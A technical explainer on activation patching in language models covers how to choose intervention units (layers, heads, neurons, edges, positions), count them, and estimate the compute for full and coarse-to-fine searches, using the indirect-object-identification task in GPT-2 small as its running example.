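# Coarse-to-fine search with activation patching: choosing intervention units and paying for the compute

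## Patching a model at different unit sizes

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs a language model on one prompt, replaces some of its activations (the internal values it computes on the way to an output) with those it computed on another prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals what algorithm it has learned. Researchers in that field usually use it for localisation, which means narrowing a large model down to the few places that matter for one task.

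A *unit* is the piece of the model that one experiment overwrites. It may be a whole layer or a single number. The *granularity* of a search is the size of the units into which it divides the model. The experimenter has to choose this size before running anything, and the choice determines both what the results can show and how many runs of the model the search requires.

### A transformer as a running sum

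Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one long vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer then adds to it twice, first from an attention block and then from an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

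The attention block's contribution is itself a sum over attention heads, which work in parallel. If $x_i$ is the stream entering layer $i$ and $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ of that layer, the stream after the attention block is

$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

Only heads move information between positions. A head reads the stream at some positions and writes to it at another, while an MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for the next token.

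Since the contributions add, an experimenter can replace one head's term in the sum without changing the other terms in that layer. Later layers then recompute from the altered stream, so a patch measures the unit together with everything downstream that responds to it.

### One experiment from start to finish

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. A simple procedure for solving the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit (a small set of units that together perform the task) of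 26 heads.

Patching needs a matched pair of prompts. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for a software library that exposes and edits the activations of such models, supplies one:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" (right answer: Mary)
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to" (right answer: John)

Both prompts are 15 tokens long, including a start marker, and differ only in the eleventh token. The metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small scores +3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted one, so it gets both right by a similar margin. The pair is typical. Across 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average and was higher 99.3% of the time.

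The experiment then runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen unit, replace that unit's activation with the stored clean value, then let the run continue.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of step 2.

A *sweep* repeats steps 3 and 4 for every unit of the chosen size, one at a time. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a sweep over the residual stream on an almost identical pair of prompts, patching one layer at one position per experiment. In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of the subject restores "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), the effect shifts to the final token and stays there. These two positions are predictable, because the prompts differ only at that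 name and the model's answer comes from the final position. The sweep shows at which layers the information moves between them, and that it does not stop at any token along the way. The first ten positions need no patching because their activations are the same on both prompts. In a model of this kind, the activations at each position depend only on the current and earlier tokens.

### The patch effect

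Write $x_s$ for the source prompt, which supplies the stored value, and $x_d$ for the destination prompt, on which the patched run takes place. For a model $M$, a metric $m$ and a unit $u$ whose activation on the source prompt is $u(x_s)$, the *patch effect* is

$$E(u) = m\big(M(x_d \mid u \leftarrow u(x_s))\big) - m\big(M(x_d)\big).$$

The arrow means "overwritten with". In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use this definition with the corrupted prompt as the source, average it over many prompt pairs and take the absolute value. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patch from the clean prompt into the corrupted run and divide the effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. On their scale, 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. For the pair above, the gap is 3.337 +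 3.202 = 6.539.

The normalised score can suggest that a patch partly restored the effect when it only removed the model's preference between the two names. Such a patch would bring the logit difference to zero, which scores 3.202 / 6.539, or about 0.49, even though the patched run doesn't favour Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn of this kind of false positive and advise checking the two logits separately. Controls also help. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) credits a set of heads with an effect only if patching them works better than two controls: patching the same number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions, and patching the same heads from a prompt that follows the same rule with different tokens.

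Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than any other metric. It is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, and it responds almost linearly to what a unit adds to the residual stream. Probabilities respond nonlinearly, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is worse for exploratory work because a unit that contributes a good deal without changing the top answer scores zero.

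A patch's effect also depends on the prompt pair. In the IOI pair, both prompts call for a name and contain the same two names, so any part of the model that detects that a name should come next behaves the same on both and shows no effect when patched. To find that part, the experimenter needs a different corrupted prompt. Some earlier work avoided writing a corrupted prompt by adding random noise to the token encodings, but Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise and swapping names identify different sets of heads. They recommend swapping names because noise may push the model into states it never enters on real text.

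### Two directions of patching

Denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run, tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which puts corrupted values into a clean run, tests whether the unit is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that the two tests can give different results. If a component C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one does not break it.

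In trained models too, a layer can be sufficient to restore a task without being necessary for it. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained a transformer on copying tasks and found that patching clean keys and values into the second attention layer restored full accuracy on one task. Removing that layer's attention barely reduced accuracy, because the first layer had already written the answer into the residual stream. When a paper reports that a layer matters, readers should check whether the experiment restored the layer's clean activations or removed its contribution.

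### The units, from large to small

| Unit | What one experiment overwrites | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The residual stream at one depth | How far into the model is the information, and at which token? |
| Attention or MLP block | What one block adds to the stream | Does this layer matter by moving information between tokens or by processing it in place? |
| Head | What one attention head adds | Which particular movement of information matters? |
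| Query, key or value | One of the three inputs to a head | Does the head matter for where it attends or for what it copies? |
| Neuron | One number in an activation vector | Does a single coordinate carry the effect? |
| Subspace | Some directions in a vector, with the rest left alone | Which of the features in this vector matters? |
| Position | Any of the above at one token only | Where in the text does the effect arise? |

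Patching in the clean residual stream at layer 8 brings in the clean output of every earlier component at that position, so a large effect there is compatible with almost any account of which components caused it. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the units used in such studies, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) conclude that layers have little explanatory power and serve best as starting points. Patching whole layers is still enough for some purposes. For example, *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) patches one layer at a time only to choose the layers for its further measurements.

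Heads are more specific, and there are few enough of them to list. But a head's output is still a vector, and Mueller and colleagues note that nearly every head has several unrelated functions. Splitting the head into its inputs helps with part of this. The query, computed at the position where the head writes, and the keys, computed at the positions it reads from, jointly set how much attention each position gets; the values are what the head then copies. Wang and colleagues used the split to explain how GPT-2 small comes to choose "Mary". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 act on the queries of the later heads that copy a name to the output, and so turn their attention away from the repeated name. A patch to those four heads' whole outputs would show that they matter without showing how. (To isolate the route, Wang and colleagues altered only what one component passes to another. The thing patched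 in that case is a connection, or *edge*.)

In many recent models, a single head is no longer a fully separate unit. Under grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, so changing those keys or values affects all of them. *Weight Patching* (2026), which transplants parameters rather than activations, treats this as a source of causal ambiguity. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* avoids the problem by overwriting each head's result after attention has been applied, when each head again has its own vector.

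"Neuron" needs the most care, because authors mean different things by it. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, by default defines an MLP neuron as one coordinate of the vectors that the MLP reads from and writes to the residual stream. It also offers the definition most interpretability papers use, in which a neuron is one of the MLP's hidden units, which are typically four times as numerous. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, and the matrices that read and write it, without changing the model's behaviour. A single coordinate of the stream is therefore a somewhat arbitrary thing to patch. A hidden unit is less arbitrary because it has its own nonlinear function, so rotating the hidden units in the same way would change the model's behaviour.

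There is still good reason to patch units smaller than a head. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) searches blocks, heads and neurons within one framework, on the grounds that heads often mix unrelated functions and that many behaviours depend on a sparse subset of neurons. However, a feature may lie along a direction that combines many neurons, in which case the right unit to patch is a subspace. There are infinitely many subspaces, so the experimenter cannot enumerate them and has to find candidates by optimisation or from a prior hypothesis.

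### Position as a second axis

The last row of the table does not fit the ordering by size, because every other unit exists at each token position and an experiment can overwrite it at one, several or all of them. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) lists one function that sweeps the residual stream by layer and position, another that sweeps heads by layer, position and head, and a third that replaces a head at all positions together. Attention patterns have two position indices, one for the token a head writes to and one for the token it reads from.

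One experiment on the IOI pair overwrites the residual stream entering layer 8 at the final token, which isolates a position but not a component. Another overwrites one head in layer 7 at all 15 tokens, which isolates a component but not a position. Neither intervention is finer than the other, and neither result can be inferred from the other.

Published "head-level" searches use different units. Zhang and Nanda patch each head at all token positions, while Wang and colleagues treat a head at a particular token as the unit. Much of Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on the token, since the heads that detect a repeated name act at its second occurrence and those that output the answer act at the last token.

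If a patch replaces a layer's entire residual stream at every position, the rest of the run is identical to the clean run, so the normalised effect is 1 for every layer. A sweep over whole layers is therefore informative only if it patches one position at a time or replaces only what each layer adds to the residual stream.

Patching by position also requires the two prompts to line up token for token, which is why the IOI pair has equal lengths. When the prompts can't be aligned, one partial solution is to patch only the last token, where attention has already mixed in information from the whole prompt. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* does this to compare prompts with and without cues to a user's identity, which may differ in length. The experiment cannot locate where in the text the information entered.

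### The planning problem

Measuring each patch effect takes a separate forward pass, and averaging over prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes. A sweep over layers takes little compute on almost any model. Kramár and colleagues observe that patching neurons at single positions can take millions or billions of passes, so they use gradients to estimate all the effects quickly at once. To get the detail of small units with compute closer to that of large ones, a search can refine only where a coarse patch has shown an effect, along whichever axis looks more promising. This works only if the coarse patch does not hide effects that a finer one would have found.

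## How many units there are and what a full search costs

A transformer's configuration and the prompt length determine how many units a sweep has to patch. Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, $G$ is the number of separate sets of keys and values per layer, $m$ is the number of hidden units per MLP, and $T$ is the prompt length in tokens. GPT-2 small has $L = 12$, $H = G = 12$ and $m = 3{,}072$, and the IOI pair has $T = 15$.

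GPT-2 small dates from 2019, so the table below also gives the counts for a current open model, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B (April 2026). *Granite 4.1 LLMs*, IBM's report on the model family, lists 40 layers, each with 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, and an MLP width of 12,800. The model is dense (it uses all its parameters on every token), so the same formulas apply.

| Unit | Formula | GPT-2 small, $T=15$ | Granite 4.1 8B, $T=15$ |
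|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | $L$ | 12 | 40 |
| Layer at one position | $LT$ | 180 | 600 |
| Head | $LH$ | 144 | 1,280 |
| Head at one position | $LHT$ | 2,160 | 19,200 |
| Query, key, value or output at one position | $L(2H+2G)T$ | 8,640 | 48,000 |
| Neuron | $Lm$ | 36,864 | 512,000 |
| Neuron at one position | $LmT$ | 552,960 | 7,680,000 |
| Edge, all positions together | derived below | 32,491 | 1,265,821 |

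The fifth row depends on $G$ because Granite's heads share keys and values in groups of four. At each position, each layer has 32 queries, 8 keys, 8 values and 32 outputs. Counting four vectors per head would give 76,800 units and list every key and value four times. Kramár and colleagues treat the output as a separate unit because it gives extra information about a head whose query hardly matters on a given prompt pair, which can happen when the query is the same on both prompts.

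"Neuron" here means a hidden unit of the MLP. In Granite, each hidden unit is the product of two numbers, and the table counts the product as one neuron.

A 15-token example may understate how much prompt length matters. With a 1,024-token prompt, GPT-2 small would have 37.7 million neuron-position units. For the same prompt length, Kramár and colleagues report 2.7 billion for Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 DeepMind language model.

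Units have to be counted differently in many of the newest open models. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes GLM-5.4 (November 2026), which runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, for a total of 106 layer applications per token. Anyone searching such a model has to decide whether the two passes through a layer are one unit or two. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to handle. Marin's base model, for example, sends each token through 8 of 384 small MLPs called experts, plus 2 that process every token. A neuron in a routed expert has a value only at the tokens sent to that expert, so if the clean and corrupted prompts take different routes, there may be no clean value to copy.

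### Where the edge count comes from

To patch a single edge, an experimenter takes the sum that one receiver reads, subtracts the sending component's usual output, and adds the stored output. Every other receiver still gets the usual output.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) derives the edge count for GPT-2 small. The senders are the token encoding, every head and every MLP. The receivers are every MLP, the final output, and the query, key and value inputs of every head. Each receiver has one edge from every earlier sender.

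Ahead of the attention block in layer $i$ (counting from 1) there are $1 + (i-1)(H+1)$ senders. Adding these up over all layers gives

$$S = L + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2},$$

which is $12 + 13 \times 66 = 870$ for GPT-2 small. The edges then fall into three groups:

- Each layer's attention block has $H + 2G = 36$ separate inputs, so attention receives $36 \times 870 = 31{,}320$ edges.
- The MLPs receive the same 870, plus one from each head in their own layer, which makes $870 + 144 = 1{,}014$.
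- The final output receives one from each of the $144 + 12 + 1 = 157$ senders.

The total is 32,491, or in general

$$E = (H+2G)\,S + (S + LH) + \big(L(H+1)+1\big).$$

Most of these edges (28,512) join two heads. Almost every pair of heads in different layers contributes, so the count grows with the square of the number of heads. When each head has its own keys and values, $E$ is close to $1.5(LH)^2$. Granite has about 9 times as many heads as GPT-2 small and 39 times as many edges. It would have 77 times as many edges if its heads didn't share keys and values.

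Parameter counts are a poor guide to this number. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, reports over 1.5 million edges for Llama-3.1-8B but only a little over 720,000 for the slightly larger Gemma-2-9B. Gemma has 16 heads per layer to Llama's 32, which outweighs its 10 extra layers. (Both figures match the formula with $G = H$, so Sun's count gives every head its own key and value inputs, although both models share them. Counting the shared inputs once would roughly halve the Llama figure.)

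Published edge counts for the same model can differ by more than a factor of ten. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) gives GPT-2 small a full graph of only 2,041 edges. Treating each attention block as a single receiver instead of 36 gives this total, $870 + 1{,}014 + 157$. Some authors also count the links from a head's query, key and value to its own output, which adds 432 edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* leaves these out because cutting one of them amounts to ablating the whole head. A claim that a circuit uses 2% of a model's edges therefore means little unless the reader knows which edges were counted. For example, 58 edges are 2.8% of the 2,041-edge graph but 0.18% of the graph with 36 receivers per attention block.

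Counting each token position separately multiplies the count again by roughly the prompt length. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small on one form of the IOI prompt, and about 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

A larger graph does not necessarily contain a larger circuit. *Circuit Condensation* further trains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then counts the edges that remain. Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many candidate edges as GPT-2 small, but its final circuits are of similar size. Across 32 combinations of task and model, the number of candidate edges was not significantly associated with circuit size. The training deliberately shrank these circuits, so the result may not carry over to ordinary models. If it does, an exhaustive search of a larger model uses nearly all of its extra compute on edges that don't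 matter to the behaviour.

### From units to forward passes

For $N$ units and $P$ prompt pairs, a full sweep takes

$$P\,(N + 2)$$

forward passes. The 2 stands for the run that supplies the stored activations and the unpatched run that serves as the baseline; all $N$ patched runs for a pair share them. With 100 pairs, a head-position sweep of GPT-2 small takes 216,200 passes, and a neuron-position sweep takes about 55 million.

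Patching every edge can take too much compute even on small models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, patched every edge of a small model that completes Python docstrings, but did not do this for their two GPT-2 small tasks because it required too much compute.

Each pass also takes longer as models and prompts grow. Nanda gives the running time of one pass as proportional to $Ld^2T + LdT^2$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The first term comes from multiplying by the weight matrices and the second from comparing tokens in attention. Doubling the prompt length therefore at least quadruples the running time of a sweep over positions, since there are twice as many units and each pass takes at least twice as long. Doubling the number of layers quadruples the running time of a sweep over heads and multiplies that of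 a sweep over edges by about eight.

Nanda uses GPT-2 XL as an example. It has 48 layers of 25 heads, which makes 120,000 head-position units on a 100-token prompt. Patching each unit takes a separate pass, but estimating all their effects with gradients takes about as much compute as four passes.

### Converting passes into compute

A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes two floating-point operations (one multiplication and one addition) per parameter per token. The rule ignores the comparison of tokens in attention, which on a 15-token prompt adds about 0.2% for GPT-2 small. According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, GPT-2 small has 124.5 million parameters, so one pass over the IOI prompt takes

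$$2 \times 124.5 \times 10^6 \times 15 \approx 3.7 \times 10^9$$

operations. With 8 billion parameters, Granite needs about $2.4 \times 10^{11}$.

The next table applies these figures to 100 prompt pairs. The times are for one GPU sustaining $10^{14}$ operations per second, about a third of the peak 16-bit speed of an Nvidia A100. Each edge patch counts as one ordinary pass.

| Sweep, 100 pairs of 15 tokens | GPT-2 small | Granite 4.1 8B |
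|---|---|---|
| Layer at one position | $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ (under 1 second) | $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ (2.4 minutes) |
| Head at one position | $8.1 \times 10^{14}$ (8 seconds) | $4.6 \times 10^{17}$ (77 minutes) |
| Edge, all positions together | $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ (2 minutes) | $3.0 \times 10^{19}$ (3.5 days) |
| Neuron at one position | $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ (34 minutes) | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ (21 days) |

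On short prompts, almost anyone with a GPU can run a full head-position sweep of an 8-billion-parameter model. Patching every edge or every neuron at every position is possible, but it is a lot of compute to use on one behaviour.

A full search takes far more compute on long prompts. For Chinchilla 70B at 1,024 tokens, one pass takes about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations. Measuring every neuron once requires 2.7 billion passes, or about $3.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, for a single prompt pair. That is about two thirds of the compute used to train the model. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

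Compute estimates for a mixture-of-experts model should use the number of parameters active on each token. Marin's base model has 535 billion parameters in total but only about 23 billion active, so its passes take much less compute than those of a dense model of the same total size.

All these figures apply only when the experimenter can read the metric from the logits after one pass. Some behaviours only show up in a longer answer, which the model then has to generate for every patch. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patched only three large units per layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream) on 215 prompts, but let the model write up to 4,096 tokens each time. For a 28-layer model that would mean $28 \times 3 \times 215 = 18{,}060$ generated answers. The sweeps took from a few hours for a model of 1.7 billion parameters to about a day for larger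 ones, on one A100-class GPU. If researchers running a study of this kind can find a single token whose logit tracks the behaviour, measuring that logit instead will probably save more compute than any change in the units.

### Savings in work and savings in time

A patched run repeats much of the unpatched run. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) explains that the model computes the value at a given layer and position from earlier layers, at that position and the ones before it. A patch therefore can't affect values at earlier layers or positions, so an experimenter who has stored the residual stream from the unpatched run can start at the patched layer and skip the layers below it.

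If the units are spread evenly over the layers, the average patched run then needs $(L+1)/2$ layers instead of $L$, which for GPT-2 small is 6.5 instead of 12. So restarting saves a little under half of the work. (Kramár and colleagues note the same reduction for a series of backward passes.)

The same reasoning applies to positions, where the savings can be larger. In the IOI pair, only the last five of the fifteen positions need patching. A patch at the eleventh token can change only the last five positions, and a patch at the fifteenth only the last one. If the earlier keys and values are stored, the average run recomputes three positions instead of fifteen. The experimenter can also skip the logits at every position except the last. This is a useful saving in GPT-2 small, where the matrix that produces the logits holds almost a third of the parameters.

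Together, these shortcuts reduce the neuron-position sweep of GPT-2 small from $2.1 \times 10^{17}$ operations to about $7 \times 10^{15}$, a factor of roughly 30. This is close to the best case. When the prompts differ from the second token onward, nearly every position needs patching, so the reduction from skipping positions shrinks. None of these shortcuts changes any measured effect, apart from rounding.

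Batching runs many copies of the destination prompt through the model together, with a different unit patched in each copy. The number of operations stays the same, but the search finishes sooner because a GPU running one 15-token prompt at a time through a small model is idle most of the time. Suppose that GPT-2 small takes 10 milliseconds per pass when it runs one prompt at a time, which is plausible for code that intervenes on activations. The 55 million passes of the neuron-position sweep would then take 6.4 days, compared with 34 minutes on a fully used GPU. The edge sweep would take 9 hours instead of 2 minutes. This gap may be why Syed and colleagues found exhaustive edge patching impractical on a model where the arithmetic alone should take so little time.

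Memory limits the batch size, since every copy needs its own activations. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) used a batch size of 1 for its gradient-based search over edges, running GPT-2 medium on 48 GB GPUs and GPT-2 large on 80 GB ones. An ordinary patching sweep needs less memory because it keeps nothing for a backward pass. The stored source activations also take up memory, and *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* moved them to the computer's main memory between runs.

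### Combinations and subspaces

The counts so far are for patching one unit at a time. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 10,296 pairs of heads, and over 2.3 million pairs of head-position units. Testing all pairs of heads is feasible, but testing all pairs of head-position units takes more than four times as many runs as patching every neuron at every position. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of units, so 144 heads have $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. A full sweep therefore covers only single units, and denoising one head at a time can miss a pair that works only together.

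With subspaces, there is no finite list to begin with. To specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional vector, one can write down $k$ independent directions, which takes $kd$ numbers. But many choices of directions span the same subspace: any invertible $k \times k$ matrix turns one choice into another. Removing those $k^2$ redundant numbers leaves

$$kd - k^2 = k(d-k)$$

free parameters. A single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream ($d = 768$) has 767, and a ten-dimensional subspace has 7,580. In Granite's residual stream, with $d = 4{,}096$, the same two cases have 4,095 and 40,860.

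Searching over all directions in an activation is infeasible, even with a very coarse grid. In GPT-2 small, the attention result of one head at one position, before projection into the residual stream, is a vector of 64 numbers, so a direction in it has 63 free parameters, each of which can vary continuously. Trying just two values for each would take $2^{63}$ passes, or about $9 \times 10^{18}$. Patching the 64 coordinates separately takes 64 passes, but tests only 64 of the possible directions.

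The practical alternative is to train the subspace by starting from a guess, measuring how well patching it works, and adjusting it by gradient descent. The compute required then depends on the number of training steps, not the number of candidates. Each step on one prompt pair takes about as long as three forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward one. Training can replace enumeration for ordinary units too. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* trains 55,465 extra parameters to decide which blocks, heads and neurons of GPT-2 small to keep, with two copies of the model in memory. However, a trained subspace applies to only one site, so covering all 180 layer-position sites of the IOI example would take 180 separate training runs. It therefore helps to know which site to search before training.

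## Searching from large units to small ones by direct patching

A coarse-to-fine search, or descent, starts with the residual stream, moves on to smaller components, and patches single connections last. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this order as a rule of thumb. The experimenter runs the model for every patch, so the effects are measured rather than estimated, but the search can miss important effects in units it never reaches.

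### The steps in order

1. Sweep the layers. In a sweep of the residual stream by layer and position, look for where the effect changes from one layer to the next, not where it is high, since the stream carries the output of all earlier layers. To choose layers, run a second sweep that overwrites only what each attention block or MLP adds, at all positions together. Keep a block if its effect is at least as large as the smallest effect worth finding in a single head. If no block passes, stop and reconsider the prompts and the metric before trying smaller units.
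2. Sweep the heads inside the kept attention blocks, again at all positions together, and leave the kept MLPs whole for now. The threshold is the same smallest effect of interest. A layer needs no further work once the effects of its kept heads add up to most of the layer's own effect.
3. Split the kept heads. Patch each one at a single position at a time, then patch its queries, keys and values separately. Here it makes sense to set the threshold relative to the head's total effect, and to keep the few positions that account for most of it. For a behaviour like IOI, where the question is which heads move which information between which tokens, the search can end here.
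4. Go on to neurons or subspaces only if a kept head or MLP still seems to do several unrelated things.

Researchers usually go through this list more than once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual manual search as a loop in which researchers patch, guess what the important components do, test the guess, and patch again until a small, stable set remains. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) write in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers often repeat the whole procedure with a slightly different dataset or granularity.

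### A worked budget

Suppose that three of GPT-2 small's 12 attention blocks pass the first threshold, and that four of their 36 heads pass the second.

| Step | Units | Patches per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Attention blocks, all positions together | 12 | 12 |
| Heads in the 3 kept layers | 3 × 12 | 36 |
| The 4 kept heads, one position at a time | 4 × 15 | 60 |
| Total for the descent | | 108 |
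| Every head at every position | 12 × 12 × 15 | 2,160 |

The descent needs a twentieth of the patches. Splitting the four heads into queries, keys and values, and patching each one at all positions together, adds only 12 more. The optional residual-stream sweep in step 1 would add 180, more than everything else combined, although it can save some later patches by showing which positions to skip.

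With $a$ kept layers and $b$ kept heads, the descent takes $L + aH + bT$ patches instead of $LHT$, so it saves more when fewer units pass. On the IOI pair, where only the last five positions can have an effect, the descent takes 68 patches and a full sweep of those positions takes 720. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit lie in 11 of the 12 layers, so a search that keeps three layers can't find them all. Keeping 11 layers and 26 heads would take 12 + 132 + 390 = 534 patches on a 15-token prompt, about a quarter of the full sweep.

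Coarse-to-fine search isn't worth the trouble for GPT-2 small, since the full head-position sweep takes seconds on a well-utilized GPU. It saves much more time with larger models and smaller units. In Granite 4.1 8B, keeping three layers and four heads takes 196 patches instead of 19,200, which cuts the running time for 100 prompt pairs from 77 minutes to about 47 seconds. For neurons, one could patch each of Granite's 40 MLPs at each of 15 positions, keep five of these 600 units, and sweep the 12,800 neurons in each. That takes 64,600 patches instead of 7.68 million, or a little over 4 hours instead of 21 days.

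### Setting thresholds

Let $\theta$ be the smallest effect worth finding in a single unit. If effects add up within a group and none of them is negative, the group's effect is at least as large as that of any member. The experimenter can then skip every group below $\theta$ without missing a unit whose effect is $\theta$ or more. Setting a higher threshold for layers than for heads removes this guarantee. Using $\theta$ for both does waste some patches. For example, a layer of 12 heads with effects of $\theta/12$ each will pass, and the experimenter will then patch all 12 heads without finding one that reaches $\theta$.

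Noise sets a lower limit on $\theta$. If a unit's effect varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.05, and an effect much below 0.1 is hard to distinguish from zero. Patching randomly chosen units of the same size gives another estimate of this limit.

Some automated searches use a relative threshold instead. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, automate path patching, which patches the edges from earlier heads into a chosen receiver. The search starts with the output logits as the receiver, and each head that passes becomes a receiver in turn. With $x$ as one head's effect and $\bar{X}$ and $\mathrm{SD}(X)$ as the mean and standard deviation over all candidate heads, a head passes if

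$$|x| - |\bar{X}| > K \cdot \mathrm{SD}(X).$$

They make $K$ slightly larger for early layers, where the scores are noisier. If no candidate's effect exceeds a floor $\varepsilon$, the search keeps no sender for that receiver. The table gives the number of heads in the resulting GPT-2 small circuit and, in brackets, how much of the model's logit difference that circuit restores. In the induction task, the model completes a name that appeared earlier in the text.

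| Floor $\varepsilon$ | IOI, $K=1$ | IOI, $K=2.5$ | Induction, $K=1$ | Induction, $K=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 115 (114%) | 27 (106%) | 107 (95%) | 23 (93%) |
| 0.01 | 34 (113%) | 21 (97%) | 8 (49%) | 8 (49%) |
| 0.02 | 23 (94%) | 13 (27%) | 8 (49%) | 8 (49%) |

So the same method, model and task can give an IOI circuit of 13 heads or 115. (Scores above 100% probably come from circuits that leave out heads working against the right answer.) In the induction results, a floor of 0.01 ends the search too early because some receiver has no sender above the floor, so the search never reaches the heads further upstream, whatever the value of $K$.

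A rule based on standard deviations also works poorly on short lists. In any set of numbers, at most a fraction $1/(1+K^2)$ can lie $K$ or more standard deviations above the mean. When all effects are positive, a sweep over 12 layers with $K=2$ can therefore keep at most two layers, even if six of them matter equally. A fixed $\theta$ is safer for the first step of a descent.

### When to stop

Two checks take little or no extra compute. One is to compare a group's effect with the sum of its members' effects, both of which the search has already measured. If a layer has an effect of 1.0 and its heads add up to 0.95, little of the layer's effect is left to explain. If they add up to 0.3, the heads interact, and testing them one at a time won't be enough. The other is to patch all the kept units together, which takes one run per prompt pair.

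How much of the model's performance the kept components should restore is partly a matter of taste. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest aiming for about 90% rather than all of it, because many components make small contributions. They would be more impressed by 1% of the components restoring 80% than by 10% restoring 90%.

### The additivity assumption

The descent relies on the effect of patching a group $g$ being roughly the sum of the separate effects:

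$$E(g) \approx \sum_{u \in g} E(u).$$

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, most patch effects add up in this way if the metric is linear in the logits. With other metrics, the sum can be far off even when the units don't interact. Suppose the logit difference in a corrupted run is −3.2, and patching either of two heads adds 2 to it. Patching both adds 4. The probability of "Mary" against "John" starts at 4%, rises to 23% with either head alone, and rises to 69% with both. The separate effects on probability sum to 38 percentage points, but the joint effect is 65. Accuracy is 0 with either head alone and 1 with both.

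Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, derive how large the interaction is when two edges enter the same component. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the changes that the two patches make to the component's input, and let $Q$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that input. For small changes, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by approximately

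$$\Delta_1^{\top} Q\, \Delta_2.$$

If everything downstream of that input is linear, $Q$ is zero and the effects add exactly. Otherwise, the error depends on the product of the two changes. Halving both changes roughly halves each separate effect but quarters the interaction. Additivity should therefore hold better for small changes than for large ones, which is a drawback for a method that begins with the largest units.

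Redundant and jointly necessary units, as in the two toy circuits described earlier, violate the assumption. If denoising works only when it restores two heads of a layer together, the search selects the right layer but finds no single head to keep. The difference between the layer's effect and the sum of its heads' effects reveals the problem, and testing all 66 pairs of heads in that layer would find the pair. In noising experiments, the assumption usually fails because of backup heads, which take over when another head is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributes 1 logit would show an effect of 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

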